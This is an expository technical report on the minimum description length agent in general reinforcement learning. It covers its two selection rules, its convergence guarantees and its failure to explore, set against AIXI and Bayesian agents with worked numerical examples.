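# The Minimum Description Length Agent in General Reinforcement Learning and Why It Is Not Optimal

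## What is the MDL agent?

The minimum description length (MDL) agent is a mathematical model of a learner that must act in an unknown world. At each step it picks the simplest description of the world that fits its experience so far and acts as though that description were true. It belongs to general reinforcement learning, a branch of AI theory that grew out of Marcus Hutter's work since 2000 on an agent named AIXI. AIXI averages over all the worlds consistent with its experience, while the MDL agent settles on one of them. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) stress that such agents model rational behaviour in general environments and should not be expected to be efficient or practical.

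### Acting in an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward may come from a human supervisor.

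A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on the history. An environment is a rule that gives the next percept, or a probability for each possible percept, based on the history and the latest action. Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability that environment ν gives to percept e after history h and action a. If that probability is always 0 or 1, the environment is deterministic. The agent does not know the true environment μ, but it has a countable set of candidates, called the environment class, and the theory assumes that μ is among them. This assumption is weak when the class is as large as the set of all computable environments.

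General reinforcement learning drops two common assumptions. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation holds everything the agent needs to choose well. Much of it also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. A video game satisfies the second assumption because a player who loses can start again, but, as Leike points out, a robot that drives off a cliff cannot. In the general setting, the history takes the place of the state. Each history is longer than the last, so the agent never meets the same one twice and cannot learn by counting what followed it before. It needs hypotheses about the whole environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses this history-based setting, which it takes from the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024)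 and extends to several agents.

The agent's aim is to collect reward, with less weight on the distant future. A discount function supplies the weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, none of them negative and with a finite sum. Let Γₜ be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is then

(1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E stands for the expectation when that policy meets that environment. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 however late it is. With finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has at least one optimal policy, meaning one that reaches the highest possible value after every history.

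The effective horizon is the number of future steps beyond which the remaining weight is negligible. Formally, for a tolerance ε, it is the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. Under geometric discounting with γₜ = 0.99ᵗ and a tolerance of one per cent, the horizon is 459 steps at every time t. With γₜ = 1/t² and the same tolerance, it is roughly 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as t increases.

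### The shortest description

The MDL principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats choosing a hypothesis as a compression problem. Suppose someone has to transmit data x. They can first send a model P, which takes K(P) bits, and then send the data in a code built for that model. The code gives short codewords to data that the model makes likely, and the codeword for x is −log P(x) bits long, with the logarithm to base 2. The principle selects the model with the smallest total length, K(P) − log P(x).

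A sequence of a hundred coin flips with ninety heads takes 100 bits to encode under the model "fair coin", one bit per flip, and about 47 bits under the model "heads with probability 0.9". The MDL principle prefers the second model if its description is less than 53 bits longer than the first's. With only ten flips, nine of them heads, the second model saves only about five bits, so the principle may well still prefer the fair coin. It selects a more complicated model only when that model shortens the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the model description.

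The length of the model itself is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, the reference machine, print a given string. To extend this to environments, Leike numbers them in a list and takes K(ν) to be the complexity of ν's number. K depends on the reference machine. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the complexities measured on them differ by at most a constant, the length of the translating program. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and for an agent with a short history it can determine which environment ranks as simplest. K is also incomputable, although the MDL principle does not strictly need it. Leike's definition accepts any assignment of lengths for which the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) over the class is at most 1, which is the condition for codewords of those lengths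 to exist.

### Two rules for choosing an environment

The MDL agent applies the principle by treating percepts as the data and actions as given. The description length under each environment therefore includes the bits needed to encode the percepts, but none for the actions. The literature contains two versions of this agent.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) defines the agent by what this report calls the simplest-unfalsified rule. The agent picks the environment with the smallest K among all those that give the history a probability above zero. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until it receives a percept to which the environment gave probability zero, then switches to the simplest one left.

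The 2017 survey gives a different rule, the penalised rule, under which improbable percepts count against an environment but don't rule it out. The loop runs as follows.

1. For every environment ν in the class, compute K(ν) − λ · Σ log ν(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ). The sum runs over all percepts received so far, hₖ is the history before step k, and λ is a positive constant.
2. Let σ be the environment with the smallest result.
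3. Take the action that the optimal policy for σ prescribes.
4. Receive the next percept from the true environment, add it to the history, and return to the first step.

With λ = 1, the quantity in step 1 is the joint code length of the MDL principle, K(ν) − log ν(percepts given actions). A larger λ gives the data more weight relative to simplicity, and a smaller λ gives it less. Aslanides and colleagues describe the rule as maximum likelihood with K as a regulariser, meaning that it looks for the environment that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. No step in the loop has the agent choose an action to gain information.

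A test world from the same survey shows how the two rules differ. The agent walks around a grid in which one tile gives a reward, and the environments in its class differ only in which tile that is. Suppose first that the tile gives the reward every time. Under both rules, the agent walks to the tile that gives the reward in its simplest environment. If it finds no reward there, it discards that environment and tries the tile from the next simplest one.

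Now suppose that the tile pays out with probability 0.75. An empty visit no longer refutes the hypothesis "the reward is here", since the hypothesis gives such a visit a probability of 0.25. No number of empty visits can refute it, so under the simplest-unfalsified rule the agent stays on the wrong tile forever. Under the penalised rule with λ = 1, each empty visit adds two bits to the hypothesis's penalty. Rival hypotheses that place the reward elsewhere receive no penalty, because they predicted the empty visit with certainty. If the next simplest rival is ten bits more complex, the agent leaves after the sixth empty visit, or after the eleventh with λ = ½. On the website that accompanies the *AIXIjs* software, Aslanides likewise explains that requiring a probability of exactly zero is too strict a test when there is noise.

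In a class of deterministic environments, the two rules choose the same environment, provided they break ties in the same way. Each factor ν(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ) is either 1 or 0, so each term −log ν(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ) is either 0 or infinite. An environment that has predicted every percept correctly therefore has a total of K(ν), and one that has failed even once has an infinite total. The smallest total belongs to the least complex environment consistent with the history, whatever the value of λ, as long as it is positive. Aslanides and colleagues describe their deterministic experiments as "effectively" having λ = 0, which is correct only if refuted environments stay excluded. Setting λ to exactly zero would remove the data from the formula, and the agent would choose the simplest environment in the class regardless of the history.

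### One environment or all of them

AIXI starts from the same ingredients. It gives each environment in a universal class (all computable environments, plus some that a technical definition adds) a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so ten more bits of complexity cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. The weighted sum of these environments is a mixture, written ξ, which is itself a rule for predicting percepts. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls AIXI the gold standard that practical general-purpose AI programs should aim for. Leike rejects that status because AIXI's performance depends so heavily on the prior, and hence on the reference machine.

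The two agents are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. After a history, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of ν into the posterior weight

2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts given actions) / ξ(percepts given actions).

The negative logarithm of an environment's posterior weight is K(ν) − log ν(percepts given actions), plus a term that is the same for every environment. So the penalised rule with λ = 1 picks the environment with the largest posterior weight. The MDL agent then acts on the mode of the distribution that AIXI averages over.

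This can make a large difference to behaviour, since the most probable environment may not be very probable. Suppose three environments remain, with posterior weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A bold policy has value 0.9 in the first and 0 in the other two, while a cautious policy has value 0.6 in all three. The MDL agent considers only the first environment, so it chooses the bold policy. AIXI computes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the bold policy and 0.6 for the cautious one, so it chooses the cautious one. Aslanides explains the contrast with two old maxims. AIXI follows both Epicurus, by keeping every explanation consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, by giving the simple ones more weight, whereas the MDL agent follows only Ockham.

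In exchange, planning takes less computation. The survey's planning algorithm has a worst-case running time that grows in proportion to the number of environments in the class when it plans with a mixture, and an agent that plans inside a single environment avoids that factor. This advantage matters only in software that uses a small class, because both agents are incomputable over the class of all computable environments.

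### Where the agent comes from

The survey credits the MDL agent's loop to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, but that paper contains only the core idea, not the whole agent. Lattimore and Hutter consider a list of deterministic environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and build a policy whose current model is the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history. They do not require the list to run from simple to complex, and remark only that their policy will probably resemble AIXI if it does. Their policy also stops following its model at random times to explore.

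Elsewhere the survey attributes "MDL agents" to Leike's thesis of November 2016, and this credit also needs qualifying. Leike defines the MDL estimator for environments, which minimizes K(ν) − log ν(percepts given actions) with no weighting constant. He then proves a result about prediction: whatever policy the agent follows, the estimator's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The section introducing the thesis's agents covers the Bayesian agent, knowledge-seeking agents, BayesExp (a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration) and Thompson sampling (which acts on an environment drawn at random from the posterior), but no MDL agent.

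The agent appears under its present name in Aslanides's master's thesis of October 2016, which Leike and Hutter supervised. This version follows the optimal policy for its chosen environment and does not explore. *AIXIjs*, the software written for the thesis, lets users run it and other agents in a browser. Because all the programs in the grid world's class are the same length apart from one parameter, K cannot rank them, so the software orders them by their position in a list, which runs row by row from the corner where the agent starts. The penalised rule came later, in the 2017 survey. Crediting the agent to Lattimore and Hutter can therefore mislead, because their optimality theorem is about a policy that explores, and the agent now called MDL does not explore.

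## What does the MDL agent learn about its environment?

The MDL agent never acts to gain information, but it still learns because it checks every percept against the environments in its class. How conclusive a single percept can be depends on whether those environments are deterministic.

### Learning by elimination

In a deterministic class, one wrong prediction permanently rules out an environment. The true environment never predicts wrongly, so the agent can never reject it. The agent tries environments in order from simple to complex, so it cannot go past the true one. Each time it changes its choice, it rejects one of the finitely many candidates before the true environment, so it eventually stops changing.

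The condition on code lengths limits how many times the agent can change its hypothesis. Every environment of complexity K or less adds at least 2^(−K) to a sum that cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 2^K of them. If the true environment has a complexity of 10 bits, at most 1,023 others can come before it, so the agent changes its hypothesis at most 1,023 times.

A Bayesian mixture makes far fewer mistakes than MDL. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) considers a mixture that predicts by weighted majority vote among the environments not yet ruled out. Each wrong prediction rules out environments holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true environment starts with a weight of 2^(−10) and never loses it, so the total can halve at most ten times, and the mixture makes at most ten errors.

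A class adapted from one of Hutter's examples shows that the larger number is attainable. It has 1,024 environments of 10 bits each, and environment number i produces i ones followed by zeros forever, whatever the agent does. The agent breaks ties in favour of the lower number, and the true environment is number 1,024. Each time the agent observes a 1, it adopts the lowest-numbered environment consistent with the observations so far, which predicts that the zeros start immediately. This prediction is wrong 1,023 times in a row. A majority vote with equal weights errs at most once, because at each step at most one of the remaining environments predicts a zero.

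Neither method limits how long learning takes. Suppose the simplest environment produces ones forever and the true one produces n ones and then zeros. The agent needs to change its hypothesis only once, but the first n observations give it no reason to do so, and n can be arbitrarily large.

The gap between the two methods persists when environments are probabilistic. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study sequence prediction without actions, where a model gives the probabilities of the next symbol. They square the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each symbol, add up the squares over all time steps, and bound the expected total. If the true model has a complexity of K bits, the bound is K · ln 2 for a Bayesian mixture and 21 · 2^K for a predictor that, like the MDL agent, picks one model and uses its predictions.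 When K is 10, the bounds are about 7 and 21,504.

Poland and Hutter show that this upper bound has the right order of growth even for coin flips. In their example, the true coin is fair, the N alternatives give heads probability ¾, ⅝, 9/16 and so on, approaching ½, and all the models have equal weight. The MDL predictor's total error is then at least (N − 4)/84. With about a million models (20 bits each), this lower bound is roughly 12,480, while the mixture's total error stays below 14. Poland and Hutter nevertheless call the behaviour tolerable in practice, because the error at any one step is small and shrinks like 1/n over a very long time. They are more worried by deterministic cases, where the error can stay large for a number of steps proportional to 2^K.

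### Learning from noisy rewards

When observations are noisy, the agent can no longer eliminate environments with certainty. For example, an agent can pull either of two arms on a slot machine. The safe arm always pays 0.4. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.1 per pull. The agent's class contains this true environment and another that is ten bits simpler, in which the risky arm pays 1 half the time and so averages 0.5. The agent starts by pulling the risky arm because that arm is better in the simpler environment.

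Under the simplest-unfalsified rule, the agent never stops pulling the worse arm. The simpler environment gives both outcomes of a pull a probability of 0.5, so no run of bad outcomes, however long, can falsify it. The agent therefore earns an average of 0.1 per pull forever, although the other arm would give it 0.4.

Under the penalised rule with λ = 1, evidence accumulates with each pull. An empty pull favours the true environment over the simpler one by log(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a payout favours the simpler one by log(0.5/0.1), or 2.32 bits. Since nine pulls in ten are empty, the true environment gains 0.53 bits per pull on average and overcomes its ten-bit disadvantage after about 19 pulls. The agent then moves to the safe arm and stays there, because both environments predict that arm's payments perfectly and the scores no longer change. With λ = ½, the switch takes about 38 pulls.

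The 0.53 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two payout distributions, a standard measure of how quickly data from one distribution provide evidence against the other. Hutter explains that when data are independent and identically distributed, the evidence against a wrong model grows at this rate per observation, so the model must eventually be rejected, however large its initial advantage. A Bayesian average over the same two environments would value the risky arm below 0.4 after about 16 pulls, so averaging saves only three pulls in this example.

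### The gridworld runs

Aslanides tested the simplest-unfalsified rule in *AIXIjs*, and the agent got stuck in the same way. He used the noisy grid world described earlier, with its payout probability of 0.75. The maze was 10 × 10, so the class had 100 environments. The agent gained 100 points for each payout and lost one point for each step without one. It planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. The standard experiment had 50 runs, usually of 200 steps each.

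The first environment on the list placed the reward on the tile where the agent started. The agent stayed there throughout the simulation, expecting 75 points per step but losing one each time. After 200 steps without a reward, the history still had a probability of about 10^(−120) under that environment. Aslanides remarks that a long enough run would end this behaviour by accident, once the computer rounded the probability down to zero. The software did not include the penalised rule, which he left as future work.

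Aslanides then set the payout probability to 1. This time the MDL agent clearly outperformed a Bayesian agent that gave all 100 positions equal weight. The MDL agent checked the tiles near the start row by row, while the Bayesian agent often left that area half searched and went deeper into the maze.

This is weaker evidence for the MDL agent than it looks. The reward happened to be near the front of the list, where the MDL agent looks first. The Bayesian agent lacked AIXI's prior, which would also have favoured the simple positions. Its short planning horizon also hurt its performance. Aslanides and colleagues found that it did worse without noise, because it rejected hypotheses so quickly that few possible reward positions remained within reach of its planner.

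The maze also shows that an agent's number of prediction errors is a poor indicator of how much reward it gets. A Bayesian agent expects to find nothing on any particular tile, so it is rarely wrong, but it still has to walk from tile to tile until it finds the reward.

### Predictions converge

For the penalised rule there is a general guarantee. Hutter's theorem of 2009 concerns a countable class of models that contains the true one, P, with complexities for which the sum of 2^(−K) is finite. Let Q be the model that minimises complexity plus code length, given the data x so far. Then, with probability 1,

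sup_A |Q(A | x) − P(A | x)| → 0

as the data grow, where A ranges over all events. This is convergence in total variation. An event may concern the entire infinite future, such as "the reward never falls below 0.4 again", and the largest disagreement about any such event goes to zero. The data need not be independent, and the process that generates them may change over time or pass points of no return.

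The proof tracks the ratio Q(x)/P(x), where x is the data, P is the true model and Q is a wrong one. Because the data come from P, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Since the ratio is never negative, it converges with probability 1. If the limit is zero, the gap between Q's code length and P's grows without bound, and the rule eventually rejects Q permanently. If the limit is positive, Q's predictions approach P's, which Hutter proves by extending a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

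That completes the proof for a finite class. With an infinite class, the agent might keep switching forever to new complicated models that each fit the data by luck. Hutter shows that this has probability zero, because such lucky fits are rare. Poland and Hutter give a convenient form of the bound, in which a model b bits more complex than the truth has a probability of at most 2^(−b) of ever matching the truth's total description length. For ten extra bits, that is less than one in a thousand.

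The theorem assumes λ = 1. Dividing the score by λ shows that the penalised rule with any other constant λ makes the same choices as the rule with λ = 1 and complexities K/λ. If λ is below 1, these complexities are larger than the original ones and the theorem still applies. If λ is above 1, they are smaller, and in an infinite class the sum of 2^(−K/λ) may diverge, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

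Leike proved that the estimated value of the policy the agent follows approaches the true value, a result called on-policy value convergence. It holds with probability 1 for every environment in the class. It follows from convergence in total variation because, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the largest difference in the probability of any event. Hutter had already proved it for geometric discounting, and Leike's version allows any discount function with a finite sum.

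The simplest-unfalsified rule has no such guarantee in a noisy world. On the slot machine, the agent using it values its own behaviour at 0.5 forever, although the true value is 0.1. Under the penalised rule, the estimate for an agent that kept pulling the risky arm would fall to 0.1. Hutter warns that the result "is weaker than it may appear", because a policy that maximises the estimated value often explores too little.

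### Models can keep changing

The agent's predictions can converge even if it never settles on a model, as in a small example from Poland and Hutter. At each step, a signal is either 1 or 0. In the true model, the probability of a 1 is ¾ at the first two steps, 15/16 at the next two, 63/64 at the two after that, and so on. In a rival model, it is ½ at the first step, ⅞ at the next two, 31/32 at the two after that, and so on. With probability about 0.47, every signal is a 1. In that case, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true model's runs 0.667, 0.778, 0.726, 0.750, and continues to alternate below and above its limit of about 0.742. If the rival's description is shorter by exactly the amount that offsets this limit, about 0.43 bits, the agent's preferred model changes at every step.

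Such switching can be very likely. In *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014), Leike and Hutter prove that for any δ between 0 and ½ there is a class in which the choice alternates between two models forever with probability at least 1 − δ. They construct a likelihood ratio that converges to 1 but crosses 1 infinitely often. The two models have equal complexity, so each crossing changes the choice. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem because the two models' predictions become indistinguishable. But Leike points out that repeatedly replacing the model takes computation.

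For an agent, endless switching can do more harm than that. On-policy value convergence concerns the policy the agent follows. At each step, the MDL agent takes the action that is optimal in the environment selected at that step. The resulting combined policy need not match the optimal policy of any one environment.

Suppose that an agent observes Poland and Hutter's signals and also has two buttons. In the true environment, it receives a reward whenever it presses the left button and its previous press was also left. In the rival environment, the same holds for the right button. If the agent's choice of environment flips at every step, it alternates between the buttons and never receives a reward. Both environments predict this, so the lack of reward doesn't count against either. Under both, the value of the agent's actual behaviour becomes nearly zero, which is correct, but the value of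 each environment's own optimal policy stays close to 1. The agent fails even though it selects the true environment at every second step, because it never follows either optimal policy for two steps in a row.

If the agent's choice of environment settles, the agent follows that environment's optimal policy from then on, and the difference disappears in the limit. Poland and Hutter prove that the choice settles with probability 1 when, under every model in the class, the symbols are independent and each possible symbol has a probability above some fixed minimum. The signals above violate the second condition because the probability of a 0 shrinks towards zero.

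The slot machine and the maze avoid this problem for a simpler reason. Their classes are finite, and each percept multiplies the likelihood ratio between another environment and the true one by a factor from a fixed finite list. If the ratio converges to a positive number, it must therefore eventually stop changing. If it converges to zero, the agent eventually rejects the other environment.

### Does the chosen environment converge to the true one?

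The environment σ that the MDL agent selects may not converge to the true environment μ, even if μ is in the class. In Leike and Hutter's example, σ does not converge to anything. Aslanides and colleagues write that their algorithm "converges with σ → μ" if μ is in the class, which is wrong if read literally.

Even when σ settles, it can settle on a false environment. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true model produces only zeros and has a prior weight of ⅛. A rival model gives the symbol 1 a probability of 2^(−t) at step t. If the rival has the remaining weight of ⅞, it starts with an advantage of 2.8 bits. An infinite run of zeros reduces this advantage by only 1.8 bits in total, because the probability the rival gives to 1 halves at each step. The penalised rule therefore keeps the false model forever, though that model's predictions are soon almost exact.

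The theorems support the weaker claim that, under the penalised rule with λ at most 1, the selected environment's predictions about what will happen to the agent, given how it behaves, approach the true ones. The predictions may remain inaccurate for actions the agent never takes. Two environments that differ only in the results of such actions will always fit the history equally well, so even in a deterministic class the agent can settle on the wrong one.

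## Why can it act badly forever, and does AIXI do better?

If the MDL agent is wrong about actions it never takes, it may lose no reward or a great deal, depending on how much those actions would have brought.

### Three criteria for long-run success

Let Dₜ be the gap between the highest possible value and the value of the agent's own policy, both calculated in the true environment from step t onwards. An agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap vanishes in the long run, whichever environment in the class is the true one. The literature has three main versions of this criterion:

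- strong asymptotic optimality: Dₜ → 0 with probability 1
- weak asymptotic optimality: (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1
- asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Dₜ] → 0

The strong criterion implies the weak criterion and the one in mean, but as Leike notes, neither of those implies the other. Suppose an agent's gap is ½ at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero at all other steps. The average gap goes to zero, so the agent meets the weak criterion. It fails the other two because both the gap and the expected gap are ½ infinitely often. Suppose instead that the gap at each step t is ½ with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, and zero otherwise. The expected gap goes to zero, so the agent meets the criterion in mean, but it fails the strong one because, with probability 1, the gap is ½ infinitely often.

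All three criteria compare the agent with the best policy from now on, given what has already happened. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal from then on, because every policy does equally badly there. An example that Leike takes from Hutter shows why the criteria are so lenient. In one environment, the first action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. No first action is right in both, so no agent could meet a criterion that counted the loss from a wrong first step. Meeting one of the three criteria therefore doesn't show that an agent avoids disasters, but failing all three does show that it is missing reward it could still get.

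### An action the agent never tries

Two actions and two deterministic environments are enough to make the MDL agent fail.

| Environment | Complexity K | "Stay" pays | "Try" pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler one | 1 bit | ½ | 0 |
| True one | 3 bits | ½ | 1 |

Both environments fit the empty history, so the agent begins with the simpler one, where staying is the better action. It stays and receives ½, as both environments predicted. The history still rules out neither environment, so the agent stays again, and it does so forever under both the simplest-unfalsified rule and the penalised rule. The agent correctly values its own policy at ½, but the best policy in the true environment has value 1, so the gap is ½ at every step. The average gap and the expected gap are also ½, and the agent fails all three criteria.

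A Bayesian agent may do better. Prior weights of 2^(−K) give the true environment ⅛ and the simpler one ½, or 0.2 and 0.8 once they are scaled to add up to 1. Under geometric discounting with rate γ, staying forever is worth ½. If the agent tries once and the true environment is as it hopes, it receives 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise it receives 0 once and goes back to staying, which is worth γ/2 in total. If w is the weight of the true environment, trying is the better choice when

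w + (1 − w) · γ/2 > ½, which is the same as w > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.09. The weight of 0.2 exceeds it, so the Bayesian agent tries, and a single try reveals the truth. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.33, which is above the weight, so the Bayesian agent stays forever, as the MDL agent does.

Equivalently, the Bayesian agent tries if the true environment is less than log(1/(1 − γ)) bits more complex than its rival. This threshold is 3.3 bits at γ = 0.9 and 6.6 bits at γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent tests less plausible hypotheses. The MDL agent stays however patient it is, even if the true environment is only one bit more complex, because it calculates the value of trying in the simpler environment alone. That value is γ/2, which is below ½ for every γ below 1.

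The underlying problem is that the MDL agent gives information no value. An experiment's result is useful if it might change a later decision. But the agent plans within a single environment and treats that environment's probabilities as certain, so its plans don't allow for a result that would revise them. It therefore values an experiment only for the reward it expects to receive while performing it.

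The agent corrects mistakes in the other direction. If the simpler environment had wrongly predicted a reward of 1 for trying, the agent would have tried, received a different reward and dropped that environment. The agent stays stuck only when its chosen environment underrates an action and the agent therefore never takes it.

### The same problem in adaptive control

Control engineers had found this problem decades before anyone defined the MDL agent. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied a controller for a system whose next state depends only on its present state and the latest action. The controller has a finite set of candidate models and a fixed policy for each. At every step, it picks the model that makes the observed data most probable and takes the action prescribed by that model's policy. They proved that the chosen model converges to one that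 gives the true transition probabilities under its own policy, but not necessarily under other policies.

Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, compare this result with an earlier one. Mandl showed in 1974 that such a controller finds the true model and becomes optimal if any two candidate models differ in their predictions for every action in every state. Under this condition, every action provides evidence about the whole model. Mete and colleagues call the condition restrictive, since even a two-armed slot machine violates it. The stay-or-try example also violates it, because both environments predict the same reward for staying.

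Borkar and Varaiya's controller has no preference for simple models, which suggests that this preference is not what makes the MDL agent fail. In the stay-or-try example, both environments fit the data perfectly, and complexity only determines which one the agent acts on. A different tie-breaking rule could just as easily commit the agent permanently to the wrong environment.

Mete and colleagues also describe a 1982 observation by Kumar and Becker that explains why the lasting errors are pessimistic. In the limit, the chosen model correctly predicts the average reward of the policy that the controller follows. That policy is the best one under the model but may not be the best in reality, so the highest average reward possible under the model can't exceed the highest possible in reality. Kumar and Becker's remedy was to favour models that allow higher rewards.

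The same reasoning applies to the MDL agent under the penalised rule with λ at most 1, provided that its choice of environment settles. On-policy value convergence then ensures that the agent ends up correctly valuing the policy it follows, so its estimate of the best possible value can be too low but not too high. Machine learning research still deals with this problem. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) cites Borkar and Varaiya's result to explain why agents that learn a model of their environment can settle on a model and a policy that agree with each other but are not optimal.

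### Why exploration can never stop

One try would have been enough in the stay-or-try example, but in larger classes no finite amount of exploration is enough, because an environment can change after the agent has stopped exploring. Leike shows this with a class of environments ν∞, ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, …, in which exploring brings more reward only after a whole effective horizon. Here is a version with numbers.

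The agent has two buttons and discounts geometrically with γ = 0.99. The safe button always gives a reward of ¼. In ν∞ the other button never gives a reward. In νₖ it gives a reward of 1 per press, but only after 69 unrewarded presses in a row, starting at step k or later. A delay of 69 steps cuts the value of a constant reward of 1 to about ½, which is still twice the value of the safe button. So once step k has passed, an agent in νₖ that keeps pressing the safe button gets a value about ¼ below optimal.

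Before step k, nothing the agent does can distinguish νₖ from ν∞. After step k, a run of 68 presses still cannot distinguish them, because neither environment gives a reward for any of those presses. To succeed in every νₖ, the agent has to keep completing the full run forever.

The MDL agent does not do this. Only finitely many of the environments νₖ can be simpler than ν∞, and the agent makes a run only when it has selected one of them. So if ν∞ is the true environment, the agent eventually makes a last run and then always presses the safe button. Suppose instead that the true environment is a νₖ in which the other button starts to work after that last run. The agent receives the same percepts as in ν∞, so it behaves the same way and loses about ¼ at every step from k onwards.

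Lattimore and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about their own policy, the predecessor of the MDL agent. They remark that its bursts of exploration "are required for optimality", because without them one could construct environments in which the policy fails.

An agent that explores forever also loses reward. In ν∞ every run of 69 presses gives up reward, so the gap keeps returning if the agent never stops making them. To meet the strong criterion, the agent must eventually stop making long runs, but some environment then changes after the last one. Lattimore and Hutter used this conflict to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. The MDL agent's failure on the strong criterion is therefore only a minor criticism, since AIXI and every other deterministic agent fail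 it too. Its failure on the other two criteria is more serious, because they allow occasional exploration as long as it becomes rare enough.

### AIXI also stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak criterion in the class of all computable environments. In 2010 Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it does not, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Leike later gave a sharper form of the theorem. If a Bayesian agent's class includes all computable environments, in at least one of them the gap is exactly ½ at every step from some point on.

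The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions, exploit and explore. Exploiting gives a reward of ½ per step. Exploring at step t starts a stretch without reward so long that the agent's value at its start is at most 1/t.

Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in μ. At those steps, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's estimate of that value would also go to zero. But μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Since exploiting is worth ½ in μ, the agent's estimate of the best available value is always at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent never explores again after some step t₀.

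The second half of the proof uses an environment that behaves like μ until t₀ and then changes so that exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts as in μ, so it never explores and collects ½ per step when it could have 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent stops exploring when further exploration no longer seems worthwhile.

AIXI has better reasons for stopping than the MDL agent, which never weighs the chance of success against what it could lose by trying. In the stay-or-try example with γ = 0.5, the Bayesian agent's beliefs give trying an expected value of 0.4 and staying 0.5, so staying is the right decision given those beliefs and that discount rate. Staying still fails the three criteria because they require success in every environment of the class, including those the agent has good reason to think improbable.

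Aslanides and colleagues saw an approximation of AIXI settle in this way in their grid world. In a 20 × 20 maze, the agent explored much of the area but missed a profitable reward tile in the upper centre and settled for a worse one lower down. In a 10 × 10 maze, it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150, even with a model that left the number and quality of reward tiles open. These runs illustrate the effect but don't isolate it, because the software's short planning horizon also makes an agent less likely to set out for distant tiles.

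In finite-state Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to any state, averaging over environments provably works and acting on a single environment does not. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the horizon as the horizon grows. Both stay-or-try environments belong to this class, since each has only one state. With the discount function γₜ = 1/t², the Bayesian agent tries within the first ten steps, whereas the MDL agent stays forever under any discount function.

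AIXI does not always do better, however. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious policy, the MDL agent outperforms AIXI if the environment it has selected is the true one, because it then benefits from ignoring the alternatives.

### Dogmatic priors

Both agents measure complexity on a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can do lasting damage. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, however poor. They define an environment that produces percepts as AIXI's original mixture ξ does while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from π. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is a legitimate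 universal prior.

As long as the agent follows π, the punishing environment assigns every percept the same probability as ξ does, so no evidence can change their posterior weights of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). A departure from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), even if ξ predicts the highest possible reward for it. AIXI follows π whenever it expects more than ε from following it. With ε = 0.01, if AIXI expects a reward of 0.02 per step from one arm of a slot machine, it will keep pulling that arm and never try another.

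Leike and Hutter also describe a prediction task in which such an agent gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. They conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorems for compression and prediction. Changing the reference machine adds at most a bounded number of errors to a pure predictor's total, but the choice of machine can permanently determine how an agent acts, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the bias.

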